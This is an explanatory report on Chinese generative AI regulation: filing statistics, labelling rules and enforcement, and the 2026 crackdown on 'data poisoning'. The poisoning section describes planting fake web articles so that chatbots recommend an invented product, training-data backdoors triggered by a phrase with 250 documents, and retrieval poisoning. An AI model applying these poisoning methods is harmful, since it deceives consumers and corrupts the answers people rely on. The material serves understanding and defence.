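By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing and 955 applications or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice. The number of filings had more than tripled since March 2025.

The CAC now publishes new figures every two months. The totals below for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the additions for January and February, and its next report under the same title gives those for March and April. The February and April totals are calculated by adding these figures to the end-of-2025 totals. The June and August rows come from two reports by the business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*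 (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| End of | New filings | Total filed | New registrations | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 446 in the year | 748 | 330 in the year | 435 |
| February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

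Beijing alone had 325 of the filed services by 28 October, about a quarter of the total, according to Sina's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

Filings rose from 72 to 120 when the campaign began, but the campaign may not explain much of the increase. If filing takes about two months, many of the companies that finished in May and June must have applied before the campaign or in its first weeks. The campaign is a more plausible cause of the later surge in registrations. But that surge may instead reflect more companies building apps on other people's models, and some may have registered because an app store asked for a registration number.

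At the end of June, as the campaign's first phase was ending, China had fewer than 1,600 filed and registered services, or about one for every nine products that officials and platforms acted on.

### Four cases

A start-up in Hangzhou that trains its own chatbot and releases it as an app, for example, needs a model filing through Zhejiang's office, with the full security assessment, and an algorithm filing. If it also sells access to other businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software use the model, the standard still counts it as a service provider. It also has a commercial reason to file, because its customers can't register an app built on an unfiled model. If it only installs the model in one factory for staff to use, the exemption for services not offered to the public should apply.

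In this case, the rules become unclear when the start-up later improves its model. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for reassessing safety in-house after an important update, but no number or test defines "important". The Interim Measures provide for changes to a filing, and the CAC recorded only one in September and October 2026. More than 1,100 services were on file at the start of that period, so there must have been many more upgrades than recorded changes. Either most upgrades don't count as changes or companies aren't reporting them.

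An app that calls an already filed model goes through a simpler process. For example, a travel company whose trip planner sends questions to such a model through an API registers with its local office, without a security assessment report, and shows the model's name and number in the app. It may well need an algorithm filing too, because the deep synthesis rules cover service providers as well as the firms that supply their technology. Registration may not be enough if the company retrains the model on its own customer records. Registration is for apps that call a filed model "directly", and a retrained model may behave quite differently from the one officials tested. A cautious company would treat the retrained model as its own and file it. The published rules don't define how much retraining makes a filing necessary.

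An app that resells a foreign model can't register unless someone has filed that model. In theory the reseller could file it, but it would need to describe the training data, show sampling records and give officials access to the model without its extra moderation. A small company with an ordinary customer account at a foreign laboratory can't do any of these, so in practice it has no lawful way to offer the app to the mainland public. App stores reached this conclusion early. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023 a leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services. The store told developers that they lacked the permits to operate in China, and it relied on the deep synthesis rules because the Interim Measures weren't yet in force.

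This doesn't shut out foreign companies. Yicai reported on 9 November 2026 that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, had completed filing for use on tablets and laptops. That is weaker evidence that a foreign model can be filed, because a foreign brand can run its service on a Chinese model. It is less certain how the rules treat foreign open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The standard's predecessor, the technical document *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), required providers building on someone else's base model to use a filed one. The model requirements in the 2025 standard don't include this rule. A Chinese company that downloads a foreign model, retrains it and can pass every test may therefore have a route to filing that it lacked in 2024. Officials could still refuse, and the reasons for their decisions aren't public.

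The last case is a user who builds a character on a host platform. The platform has to file or register its service, but the rules, read literally, don't make clear whether the user has to do anything. The standard's definition of a service provider includes individuals, and registration covers any public "application or function" that calls a filed model through an API "or other means", which could describe the character. But it is more natural to see the platform as the provider and the user as its customer. The number of registrations supports this reading, since the whole country had only 598 at the end of June 2026, far fewer than one would expect if platforms were registering characters one by one.

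The rules on human-like AI that took effect in July 2026 put a further duty on the host if its characters offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend but not an ordinary customer-service bot. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou, the provider must carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service or adds such a feature, when new technology substantially changes the service, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. These triggers make sense for a platform, but they don't settle whether a single hugely popular character needs its own assessment. If the detective's creator moves it into a separate app, though, the creator is offering a service to the public and would probably have to register.

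The Shanghai figures suggest that most of the 14,000 products were user-built agents, whose makers had nothing to file. If so, a missing filing can't have been the main problem with most of them, even though the CAC listed that offence first. Platforms more likely removed them for their content or because the host had filtered them badly.

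## What labels must AI-made content carry?

AI-made content in China generally needs both a notice that people can see or hear and a label in the file's metadata that software can read. Both requirements took effect on 1 September 2025. The filing requirement applies to companies, but anyone who posts an AI-made video has a duty to label it.

These duties come from *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or the labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued with the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator. The measures set out who must label what, and the national standard GB 45438-2025, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), gives the details, including the height of the lettering. This standard is mandatory, unlike the one for security assessments, which has a "T" in its number to show that it is only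 recommended.

### What a visible label must say

A visible text label must contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and describe the content as "generated" or "synthesised". The standard also sets different rules for each medium.

| Content | Form of the label | Position | Size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | words, or a small corner mark containing "AI" | beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | legible font and colour |
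| Image | words | edge or corner | letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | spoken words, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | beginning, end or a suitable point in the middle | normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | words | edge or corner of the opening picture, with optional repeats later | letters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds |
| Virtual scene | words | edge or corner of the opening screen | letters at least 5% of the shortest side |

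The audio rhythm is Morse code for "AI". It's less intrusive than a spoken notice, but a listener who doesn't know Morse will hear only beeps.

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high, which is easy to read. But the label can last only two seconds, so someone who joins a ten-minute video late would miss it. The labelling measures also require a notice around the video as it plays, which partly makes up for this. Chatbots can keep a line of text on the screen instead of marking every answer.

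Regulators have since proposed stricter rules for some formats. Xie, Ren and Zhou describe an April 2026 draft that would require a "digital human", such as a virtual presenter, to carry a label for as long as it is on screen. In June, according to the technology site IT Home (2026), the broadcasting regulator proposed requiring a notice in an obvious position on AI-made micro-dramas, which are series of very short episodes.

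Services that might confuse or mislead the public must add a visible label. The standard's examples are chatbots, voice cloning, face-swapping, music, image and video generators, and any other service that generates content or significantly changes it. An app that brightens a photo is probably exempt, but neither document defines a significant change or specifies how much of a video must be AI-made before it needs a label. A film-maker who adds an AI-made sky to real footage can't be sure whether a label is required, and would be safer adding one.

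### What the embedded label records

The embedded label is a short string of text in the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC", for AI-generated content. The standard requires it to record:

- whether the content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made (coded 1, 2 or 3)
- the name or code of the company that provided the AI tool
- that company's unique number for the content
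- the name or code of the platform that distributed it
- the platform's unique number for the content

When the AI tool first writes the label, it also puts its own details in the fields meant for the platform. A file may contain only one such label, so a platform presumably updates those fields when someone posts the file.

None of the required fields identifies the user. An investigator with a suspicious video could see which company's tool made it, then use the video's number to ask that company who requested it. The company could answer only if it had kept the records.

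The string also has two reserved fields, which companies can use for security information such as a digital signature. A signature can help reveal changes to the label, but it doesn't help if the whole label is missing. A digital watermark, a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, could still be present even then. The labelling measures encourage watermarks, but the standard doesn't require them.

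### One video from app to viewer

Suppose someone uses an AI app to make a 30-second video of a flooded street, then posts it on a short-video platform.

Before making an app available, the app store must ask the developer whether the app generates AI content and, if so, check the developer's material on labelling. The developer must also submit this material when it goes through algorithm filing or a security assessment.

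When the app makes the video, it must add both labels. Any copy the user downloads or exports must still have the visible label. The app's user agreement must explain how the labels work.

A company may provide a copy without a visible label if a user asks for one, as an advertising agency might. Its user agreement must make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the company must keep, for at least six months, a log of who received the copy. This exception covers only the visible label, so the file should still have the embedded one.

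The user must tell the platform that the video is AI-made and use the platform's labelling function. The measures also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, or from providing tools or services for doing so.

The platform must check the file's metadata rather than rely only on the user's answer, and the result determines what it tells viewers.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers | Code in the metadata |
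|---|---|---|
| The metadata clearly says the content is AI-made | it is AI-made | 1 |
| No embedded label, but the user declares it | it may be AI-made | 2 |
| No embedded label and no declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other signs of AI | it is suspected of being AI-made | 3 |

In all three cases, the platform puts a prominent notice around the video and adds its own name or code and a content number to the metadata. If a user says they made the video with AI, the notice says only that it "may be" AI-made. The platform has only the user's word, and the user could be wrong or joking.

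If the platform finds no embedded label, declaration or sign of AI, the flood video appears without a notice. The measures don't specify how hard a platform must look or how accurate its detection software must be, and they give no procedure for someone whose genuine footage gets a "suspected" notice. They leave each platform to choose how sensitive its detector should be. A more sensitive detector would catch more fake floods but would also flag more real ones, and people might then ignore a real warning.

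They don't set their own fines either. Officials have to apply the penalties in other laws and rules.

### The compulsory choice for short videos

In May 2026 the CAC made labelling a compulsory step in posting a short video. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling* (2026) dates the order to 12 May, twelve days into the AI campaign. It covers much more than AI. Before posting, an uploader must now choose from six options:

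- contains fictional or dramatised content
- contains AI-generated content
- contains marketing information
- reposted content
- personal opinion
- no label needed

In March, the CAC complained that platforms' labelling standards were inconsistent, which let staged stories, marketing and AI-made videos go unlabelled. *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (Yang, 2026) reported that six large platforms had by then added labels to about 600,000 existing videos. The May order extended this work to platforms across the country. According to China Daily, they must check new videos, review old ones in batches, correct bad labels and warn the people who posted the videos.

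The last option is for videos of real events. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) says viewers don't see this label. So a viewer who sees no label can't tell whether the uploader declared the video genuine or the platform hasn't checked it yet.

The options also overlap. An AI-made advertisement fits both "AI-generated" and "marketing", so if the platform accepts only one choice, the uploader could pick "marketing" and not disclose the use of AI. The labelling measures would still require a declaration that the content is AI-made.

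Any such menu works only if users are honest. Someone who wants people to believe the flood happened will choose "no label needed", and the platform then has to catch the video through the embedded label or its own detection software.

### Enforcement before and during the campaign

The February 2026 action against 13,421 accounts was the first major enforcement the CAC had disclosed since labels became mandatory, according to *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) dates the action to 12 February. Li says the accounts were removed, but TechNode reports only that they were penalized.

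Even this action covered more than labelling. TechNode lists fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and maliciously invented incidents among the violations, so we can't tell how many of the posts would have been acceptable with a label. A label doesn't make a harmful video lawful, and the CAC lists false information and poor labelling as separate offences in its 2026 campaign.

On 28 April, two days before the campaign began, the CAC announced action against three AI services owned by ByteDance, the company behind Douyin. Reuters names them as Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) uses the English names CapCut for Jianying and Dreamina AI for Jimeng AI. The authorities summoned those responsible, ordered corrections and issued warnings and penalties. The CAC gave no details, according to Reuters.

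This case may matter more than its size suggests, because an app that fails to add labels can affect every video its users make, not just one account's posts. Platforms that receive those videos must then rely on declarations and detection.

The largest figure came on 3 May, when the CAC reported action against more than 98,000 accounts. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, wrongly attributes the whole number to unlabelled AI content.

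The notice is about "self-media", accounts that individuals or small teams run outside the official press. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) summarises it as covering three failings: not labelling AI-made content, not citing sources for news and public policy, and not disclosing fiction. The 98,000 accounts are the total for all three, and the summary doesn't say how many failed to label AI-made content. The notice's Chinese title, which appears in a list of related stories on Yicai's website, is about self-media failing to label their sources of information, which suggests that sources were the main concern.

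The figure of 98,000 accounts also did not come from the AI campaign, which was then three days old. The total later reported for the campaign's whole first phase was only 26,000 accounts.

Two later reports cover other kinds of labelling that are easily confused with AI labelling. *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (Cui, 2026), published on 10 July, reports two months of results from the short-video order. Platforms had cleared more than 241,000 videos, acted against over 21,000 accounts and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. But the cases the CAC publicised were staged dramas, such as a "single father" delivering takeaways with his child, and none mentions AI. On 27 July, Xinhua carried a follow-up to the May notice on sources, under the same title. Its examples are accounts that reposted foreign news with no source or only a vague attribution such as "foreign media reports".

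| Date of report | Labels at issue | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | AI | 13,421 |
| 3 May | sources, AI and fiction | 98,000 |
| 10 July | all the short-video labels | 21,000 |
| 27 July | sources | 3,704 |

Only February's total is specifically about AI labels, so adding the other three to it would greatly exaggerate how many people the CAC has penalised for hiding their use of AI.

The AI campaign itself has produced no separate total for labels. Xinhua reports that in the second phase, the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qianwen and Wenxin Yiyan tightened their labelling, and app stores retested some of the apps they already offered. The CAC publicised seven groups of cases from that phase but didn't describe a missing label as the offence in any of them.

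### Are the labels there, and do they last?

State broadcaster CCTV tested the short-video order in early June, less than a month after it came out. For *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026), its reporters tried to post videos on 12 platforms. Ten required them to choose one of the six options, but JD.com and Baidu's publishing service, Baijiahao, let them post without choosing one.

These 12 platforms had been piloting the labels since March, so they had more time to prepare than the rest of the industry. Smaller platforms may well have done worse. Cui reports that the CAC told local offices to summon some small and medium-sized platforms that hadn't fully applied the order. But JD.com and Baidu may have fixed the problem soon after the broadcast.

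CCTV tested whether the menu appeared, not whether people answered truthfully or whether the platform detected false answers. The 1.275 million corrections suggest that wrong and missing labels were common. They don't give an error rate, because they cover all kinds of label and include videos posted before the order, and the number of videos checked isn't given.

There is even less evidence on whether labels survive editing, cropping or reposting. A visible label generally lasts only as long as the part of the content that carries it, and metadata can get lost when software processes a file. Watermarks are often harder to lose by accident, but they can also be destroyed. *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling* (2026), by Li Wenlong, a law professor at Zhejiang University, discusses the four main approaches: metadata, watermarks,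 software that looks for patterns typical of AI, and searches for a match among stored content. Each has drawbacks, and regulators tend to combine metadata and watermarks.

China's rules require metadata but make watermarks optional. If the metadata disappears and the tool added no watermark, the platform has to ask the user or look for signs of AI. Researchers could measure how often that happens with a fairly simple test. They could make a few hundred videos with the main Chinese apps, post and repost them on the main platforms, and count how many still had each label at the end. Researchers don't seem to have published a test of this kind for the Chinese system.

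## What counts as data poisoning or an unsafe dataset?

In GMTEight's translation of the launch notice, the CAC used "data poisoning" to mean tampering with training data, forging authoritative data, and malicious generative engine optimization (GEO). GEO is the practice of shaping web content to suit AI systems. The CAC didn't define "malicious", so it's unclear how much GEO a company can lawfully do. Using unsafe training data is a separate offence, which a developer can commit even if nobody deliberately planted bad data.

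### The broadcast of 15 March 2026

On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV held its annual consumer rights gala, a prime-time programme that exposes companies for cheating their customers. One segment covered firms that charge a fee to get products into chatbots' answers. The fullest account is CCTV's own text, which the news site Huanqiu published as *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*.

CCTV's reporters looked up GEO services online and visited a well-known vendor. Its manager, Wang, said the company had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any platform. It did this by publishing promotional articles for AI models to collect. Wang said the models' algorithms changed every week, so the company had to keep publishing.

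An industry insider then showed the reporters how it worked. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System on a shopping site and invented a smart wristband, the Apollo-9, with absurd features such as "quantum entanglement sensing". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake user feedback and a rating that put the wristband first in its industry. It posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

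Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot what the Apollo-9 was like. The chatbot repeated the invented features and concluded that the wristband would suit older people and health enthusiasts. Its source was one of the articles from that morning.

Over three days the insider used the program to post 11 more articles: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". The insider then asked AI models for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product. Two models recommended the Apollo-9 and placed it near the top.

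Some reports in English changed the story. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that the reporters had invented the product and that two models began recommending it within hours. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) describes several platforms recommending it "without prompting". City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) distinguishes between asking a chatbot about the Apollo-9 by name and asking it about wristbands in general. A chatbot that looks up "Apollo-9" will find only the fake articles, so nothing contradicts them. To get into a general list of wristbands, which is what a paying client wants, the Apollo-9 had to compete with real products.

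CCTV also interviewed Li, who ran the Liqing system. Li admitted the practice was improper but said businesses liked it and hoped to poison AI answers themselves while nobody else did. Some paid to harm a rival, a service that CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's English-language channel, called "competitor-smearing". Li also described websites that publish hundreds of articles a day for clients, at a few dozen yuan each. China Media Project, citing the Shanghai outlet Sixth Tone, says a three-month GEO subscription costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan.

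The demonstration shows that a cheap program can get a fake product recommended, but it's much weaker evidence of how often this works. CCTV didn't name the AI models or say how many the insider tried, and chatbots often answer the same question differently when asked again.

The AI companies played down the problem. Cheng reports that ByteDance said such systems hadn't affected its chatbot, Doubao, while Alibaba said similar technology hadn't affected the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement may well be true, but a model with sound reasoning can still give a bad answer if it relies on a fake review.

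### Why data poisoning entered the campaign

The CAC launched its campaign 46 days after the broadcast. It didn't explain why it had included data poisoning, but parts of the launch notice closely match the programme. For example, the offence of selling poisoning tools on e-commerce platforms covers how the insider got the Liqing system, and the one about unchecked sources fits the chatbot that relied on a single article.

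This would fit the gala's history. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an analysis on an advertising lawyers' blog, describes the programme as a policy signal that has often come before enforcement campaigns. About ten years earlier, the programme exposed abuses in targeted advertising, and several years of campaigns and legal changes followed.

Officials were already concerned before March. In January, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices advertising and competition, identified AI-generated advertising as a major challenge, according to CGTN. GALA reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, held meetings early in the year on false data and forged sources.

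Data poisoning was also a political concern. China Media Project found a November 2025 article, in a journal under the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, that warned of data poisoning and attacks by "hostile forces". Four days before the gala, the senior political adviser Miao Wei wrote in the People's Daily about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a phrase associated with fears of Western influence. China Media Project concludes that Miao's article was part of a coordinated campaign. That's possible, but the gala happens every March, so the timing alone is weak evidence. More likely, the broadcast gave the CAC a popular example of a problem that several agencies were already discussing.

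### Training data, web pages and ordinary marketing

People use "data poisoning" for at least two different things, and sometimes stretch it to cover a third that may be harmless. Lian Yunbo, an AI expert at CAICT, warned against treating them all as the same thing in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026).

One form of data poisoning is corrupting a model's training data. The model learns from the false or harmful material, which can then affect its answers even when it doesn't search the web. The developer may have to retrain the model to remove the effect.

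Another method is planting web pages for chatbots to find. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and base their answer on the results, a process called retrieval-augmented generation. The planted pages don't change the model. Lian compared planting them to giving the AI a reading room full of doctored material. If the same claim appears on many tidy pages that seem to come from different sources, the model may present it as a consensus.

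The last is ordinary marketing aimed at AI answers. A company might rewrite its product page so a chatbot can easily find and quote the correct battery life. *What Generative Search Engines like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu et al., 2026) describes a system that learns which kinds of page AI search engines tend to use and rewrites pages to match. In tests on three sets of queries, the system made pages more visible without making the search engines less useful.

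The broadcast showed only web pages being planted. The chatbot relied on an article from the same morning, and two hours is far too short to train and release a new model. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, wrongly describes GEO as poisoning training data. A developer could later collect the same fake reviews and train a model on them, but CCTV didn't test this.

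### How much planted material is enough?

Researchers have shown that a few hundred documents can change how a model behaves, though people often overstate the best-known result. An AI-generated summary in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) cites research by the AI company Anthropic as showing that 250 malicious documents can skew a model's outputs.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training models of four sizes, the largest about 20 times bigger than the smallest. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach the models to write gibberish whenever they saw a certain phrase. Using 100 documents didn't work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. So an attacker may need a roughly fixed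 number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. But the experiment tested only gibberish, which is much easier to detect, and probably easier to teach, than a preference for one brand of wristband.

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested a kind of data poisoning closer to false advertising by replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers but did as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

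Such small amounts are hard to find by sampling, which is how China's security assessment checks training data. If 250 of ten million documents are bad, a random sample of 4,000 will miss all 250 about nine times out of ten, and a sample that included one would still pass.

Planting material for retrieval can take even less. In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), Zou and colleagues added five false texts per question to a database of millions of texts, and the model gave the researchers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. They knew the exact questions in advance, and their database had none of the spam defences a search company might use.

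*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test on the open web. Researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools for the English-language web cited it within a week, but the tools didn't pick up most of the researchers' other topics. The invented concept likely succeeded because no other pages covered it, as with the first question about the Apollo-9.

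Caixin Global reports that listed companies and their PR firms meet generative engine optimisation (GEO) vendors before earnings announcements to influence what chatbots tell investors. The vendors guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask will see the client's version, but this is a sales claim and deserves some scepticism.

Caixin Global also uses Anthropic's finding to argue that filtering by platforms is unlikely to be enough. But the 250 documents were in training data, and most GEO works through retrieval. A chatbot company can stop using a bad website as soon as it discovers the problem, without retraining its model.

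### Where lawful GEO ends

The boundary between optimization and poisoning depends mainly on whether the content is honest. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, Nankai University competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026) argue that publishing true, checkable information to win AI recommendations is normal competition, and that posting it many times doesn't make it unlawful. They would look at whether the content is true, whether the company spread it by fair means, whether readers can tell it is promotion, and whether it misleads consumers or harms competition.

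A company that makes blood-pressure monitors should be fine if it publishes its real test results and sends them to 20 review sites. If it invents a hospital doctor who recommends the monitor, it is breaking the law. It might also pay for 20 articles that truthfully praise the monitor's accuracy but never mention that it often breaks. Chen and Zhu think selective promotion like this could be misleading as a whole even if each statement is true, and that whether it is illegal would depend on the evidence.

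Disclosure is also difficult. GALA notes that China's Advertising Law requires advertisements to be identifiable. Even if a company marked all 20 articles as advertising, a chatbot could leave that out of its summary. The user would then see what looks like neutral advice, and it isn't obvious who should be responsible.

Ge (2026), in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, proposes tests of truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. A company that publishes thousands of accurate but nearly identical articles online might fail the proportionality test. Chen and Zhu would not presume wrongdoing from the number of articles alone.

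The practice people call "poisoning" is usually easier to punish as false advertising than as disruption of an AI service, because officials have less to prove. Chen and Zhu say that if a vendor invents a ranking, officials can treat it as false advertising without showing that a chatbot repeated it or that anyone believed it. To show that the vendor disrupted the AI service, officials would need evidence of technical interference. One wrong answer wouldn't be enough, and they would probably need repeated tests over time and records of what the vendor posted.

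Chen and Zhu say a client who orders fake reviews would normally bear the main responsibility, but a vendor who knowingly helps can also be liable. They think an AI company shouldn't be liable every time it cites a false page, but that it can't excuse itself by saying its technology is neutral.

### Fines, a court case and voluntary standards

Cheng reported that China had no specific rules on GEO services in March 2026. Officials and judges have since relied on general laws. In Caixin Global's article, law professor Zhao Binghao argues that these laws leave the definition of GEO abuse, liability and penalties unsettled. Chen and Zhu respond to this kind of criticism by saying that the laws exist but are sometimes hard to apply. The first cases support Chen and Zhu's view, at least where someone has invented a ranking.

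The market regulator of Beijing's Chaoyang district fined the GEO company Baifu 50,000 yuan. Officials had inspected its office on 21 May, during the campaign's first phase, although the reports don't connect the case to the campaign. According to National Business Daily's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026), the inspectors found six fake award plaques, which had cost 2,400 yuan. Baifu had also claimed a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate. It had adapted these claims from competitors' advertising and spread them online to raise its position in AI answers.

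The officials also said Baifu used chatbots to write promotional articles for clients, paid agencies to place them, and promised a place in the top three or top five AI results. It didn't check whether the articles were true. But the violations in the report are Baifu's claims about itself, and the company stressed in its apology that the case concerned only its own publicity. The fine is therefore limited evidence of how regulators will treat GEO for clients.

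In October, the Shenzhen market regulator fined a small provider the same amount, 50,000 yuan, for working out what AI models tend to include and inventing rankings in bulk, according to IT Home's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). Caixin Global puts the price of a quarter's GEO service for a listed company at about 50,000 yuan, so a single such client could cover the fine in three months.

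The court case is about search engines, though some coverage describes it as AI poisoning. A software company used AI to write tens of thousands of articles about competitors' inventory software and put them on its own website. People who searched for a competitor's product found these articles and ended up on the company's site. CCTV's *警惕套路！利用AI批量生成软文“搭车”引流被判侵权* (2026) reports that a court in Wuxi found this to be unfair competition and awarded the competitor 3,000 yuan. China's Supreme People's Court published it in September as one of nine model cases. MLex's *China courts clarify unfair-competition risks for AI, digital conduct* describes the nine cases as showing how existing rules apply to AI content and other new practices. Other judges may follow the reasoning, but damages this small would deter few companies.

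Two new documents may help define honest GEO. In June the national market regulator issued a guide on data and rankings in advertisements. *去话术滤镜，反营销内卷* (Li, Ni, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can't escape the ban on superlatives by claiming to be "number one" in an area smaller than a province or in a niche narrower than the official industry categories. The guide isn't about AI, but inventing a niche is an easy way to produce a ranking for a chatbot to quote.

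*China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes voluntary standards for how GEO vendors measure results, write contracts, set prices and avoid manipulation. A dishonest vendor can ignore them, but they may be more useful to clients, who can write them into their contracts.

### Duties on training data and open-source models

Developers are responsible for their models' training data. The 2023 Interim Measures require them to use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. They must also take effective steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse.

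The launch notice also makes it an offence for a dataset to have thin coverage or too little good text. These rules are harder to enforce than a ban on harmful material, because a developer can delete a pornographic image immediately but may need months to find enough good text on a neglected subject, and the notice doesn't specify how much is enough.

If someone plants false documents and a developer trains on them without proper checks, the developer is a victim of data poisoning but can also be guilty of a separate offence, failing to keep the data safe. An attacker may need so few documents that even a careful developer could miss them.

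Sites that host open-source models and datasets must also screen uploads and act quickly on high-risk files. The notice doesn't define "high-risk", and a large dataset may contain millions of items, so a host can realistically read only a sample.

A host also needs to know what a dataset is for, because researchers collect insults, scams and dangerous requests to teach models to refuse them. China's security assessment requires companies to keep a list of questions their models should refuse. If a company published its list to help others, a keyword filter might well flag it as harmful.

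### The nine delisted datasets

The CAC appears to have published only the number of open-source datasets it acted against, which was nine. Its July statement doesn't identify the datasets or their hosts, describe their contents or give the rules they broke, and MLex adds no details. They may have contained banned political material, pornography, stolen personal information or copyrighted books. The notice covers many faults besides poisoning, so the datasets weren't necessarily poisoned.

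The figure of nine is also hard to judge without knowing how many datasets the hosts checked and how many people had used the ones they took down. Even one popular dataset could have helped train hundreds of models, but it's also possible that nobody used any of the nine. Delisting stops new downloads from the dataset's page, but it doesn't delete existing copies or change models already trained on the data.

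## How are violating products found, and what happens to them?

What happens to a product depends largely on whether it runs on another company's platform. A host that finds a lewd chatbot character can take it offline under its own user agreement without involving officials. Judging by the Shanghai figures, hosts probably handled most of the 14,000 products this way. If the product is a stand-alone app or website, officials may summon its operator, order corrections or tell app stores to delist the app. They can also fine the company, though their published cases rarely mention fines.

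### Where cases come from

In the first phase, Beijing's office found cases through the platforms' own checks, routine patrols, technical screening, and leads that officials then verified. The July statement, which Xinhua reprinted, describes these as one linked arrangement that led to the removal of a batch of apps and accounts. The arrangement is specific to Beijing, although other offices used some of the same methods.

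Platforms are in the best position to find bad agents because they hold every character's description and often its conversations. But they may leave up a popular bad character because it brings in users, or delete harmless ones for fear of a summons from the regulator. The CAC hasn't published anything that shows which mistake is more common.

Platforms missed some violating products in 2025. China Media Project found that Tencent had been taking down "one-click undress" apps during that year's campaign, but it also found a mini-app called "Many of You" that cloned the voice in any recording a user uploaded.

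The CAC hasn't explained what a patrol involves. The best description of a similar process comes from another agency, the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation, which pays an outside firm to search the internet for malicious uses of AI. The firm sends its findings to the city bureau, which passes each one to a district office, and the district office reports back on what it did. If the CAC's local offices work similarly, contractors may do much of the patrolling.

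"Technical screening" could mean many things, and it works much better for some offences than others. Software can compare an app's name with the published lists of filed and registered services, or check a video's metadata for the embedded label. To test a chatbot's filters, an inspector has to send it sensitive questions and judge the answers. Data poisoning is even harder to detect, because a poisoned model can behave normally until someone asks about the product the poisoning targets.

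Expert testing can find faults that a check of the paperwork would miss. In a 2025 security exercise, 559 "white hat" hackers, who look for security holes with permission, tested 15 AI products from ten Chinese companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models, according to He Jing (2025) in *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The national computer emergency response team published the typical problems and advised companies to strengthen their defences. The exercise was not part of either campaign, but it suggests that a determined search would find flaws in almost any AI product.

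The police also inspect AI services under their own rules. The deep synthesis provisions, which cover technology such as face-swapping, make the CAC the coordinator, but the police and the telecoms regulator keep their own supervisory powers. On 6 December 2026 the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau described a year of inspections of models and services that had already filed or registered. According to National Business Daily, the bureau found that most operators focused on preventing the model from giving unacceptable responses, and had little verifiable control over its output or over where data went. Many had bought security equipment they didn't use or written rules they didn't follow. The bureau warned that a rule may count as evidence of mismanagement if the company can't show it has followed it.

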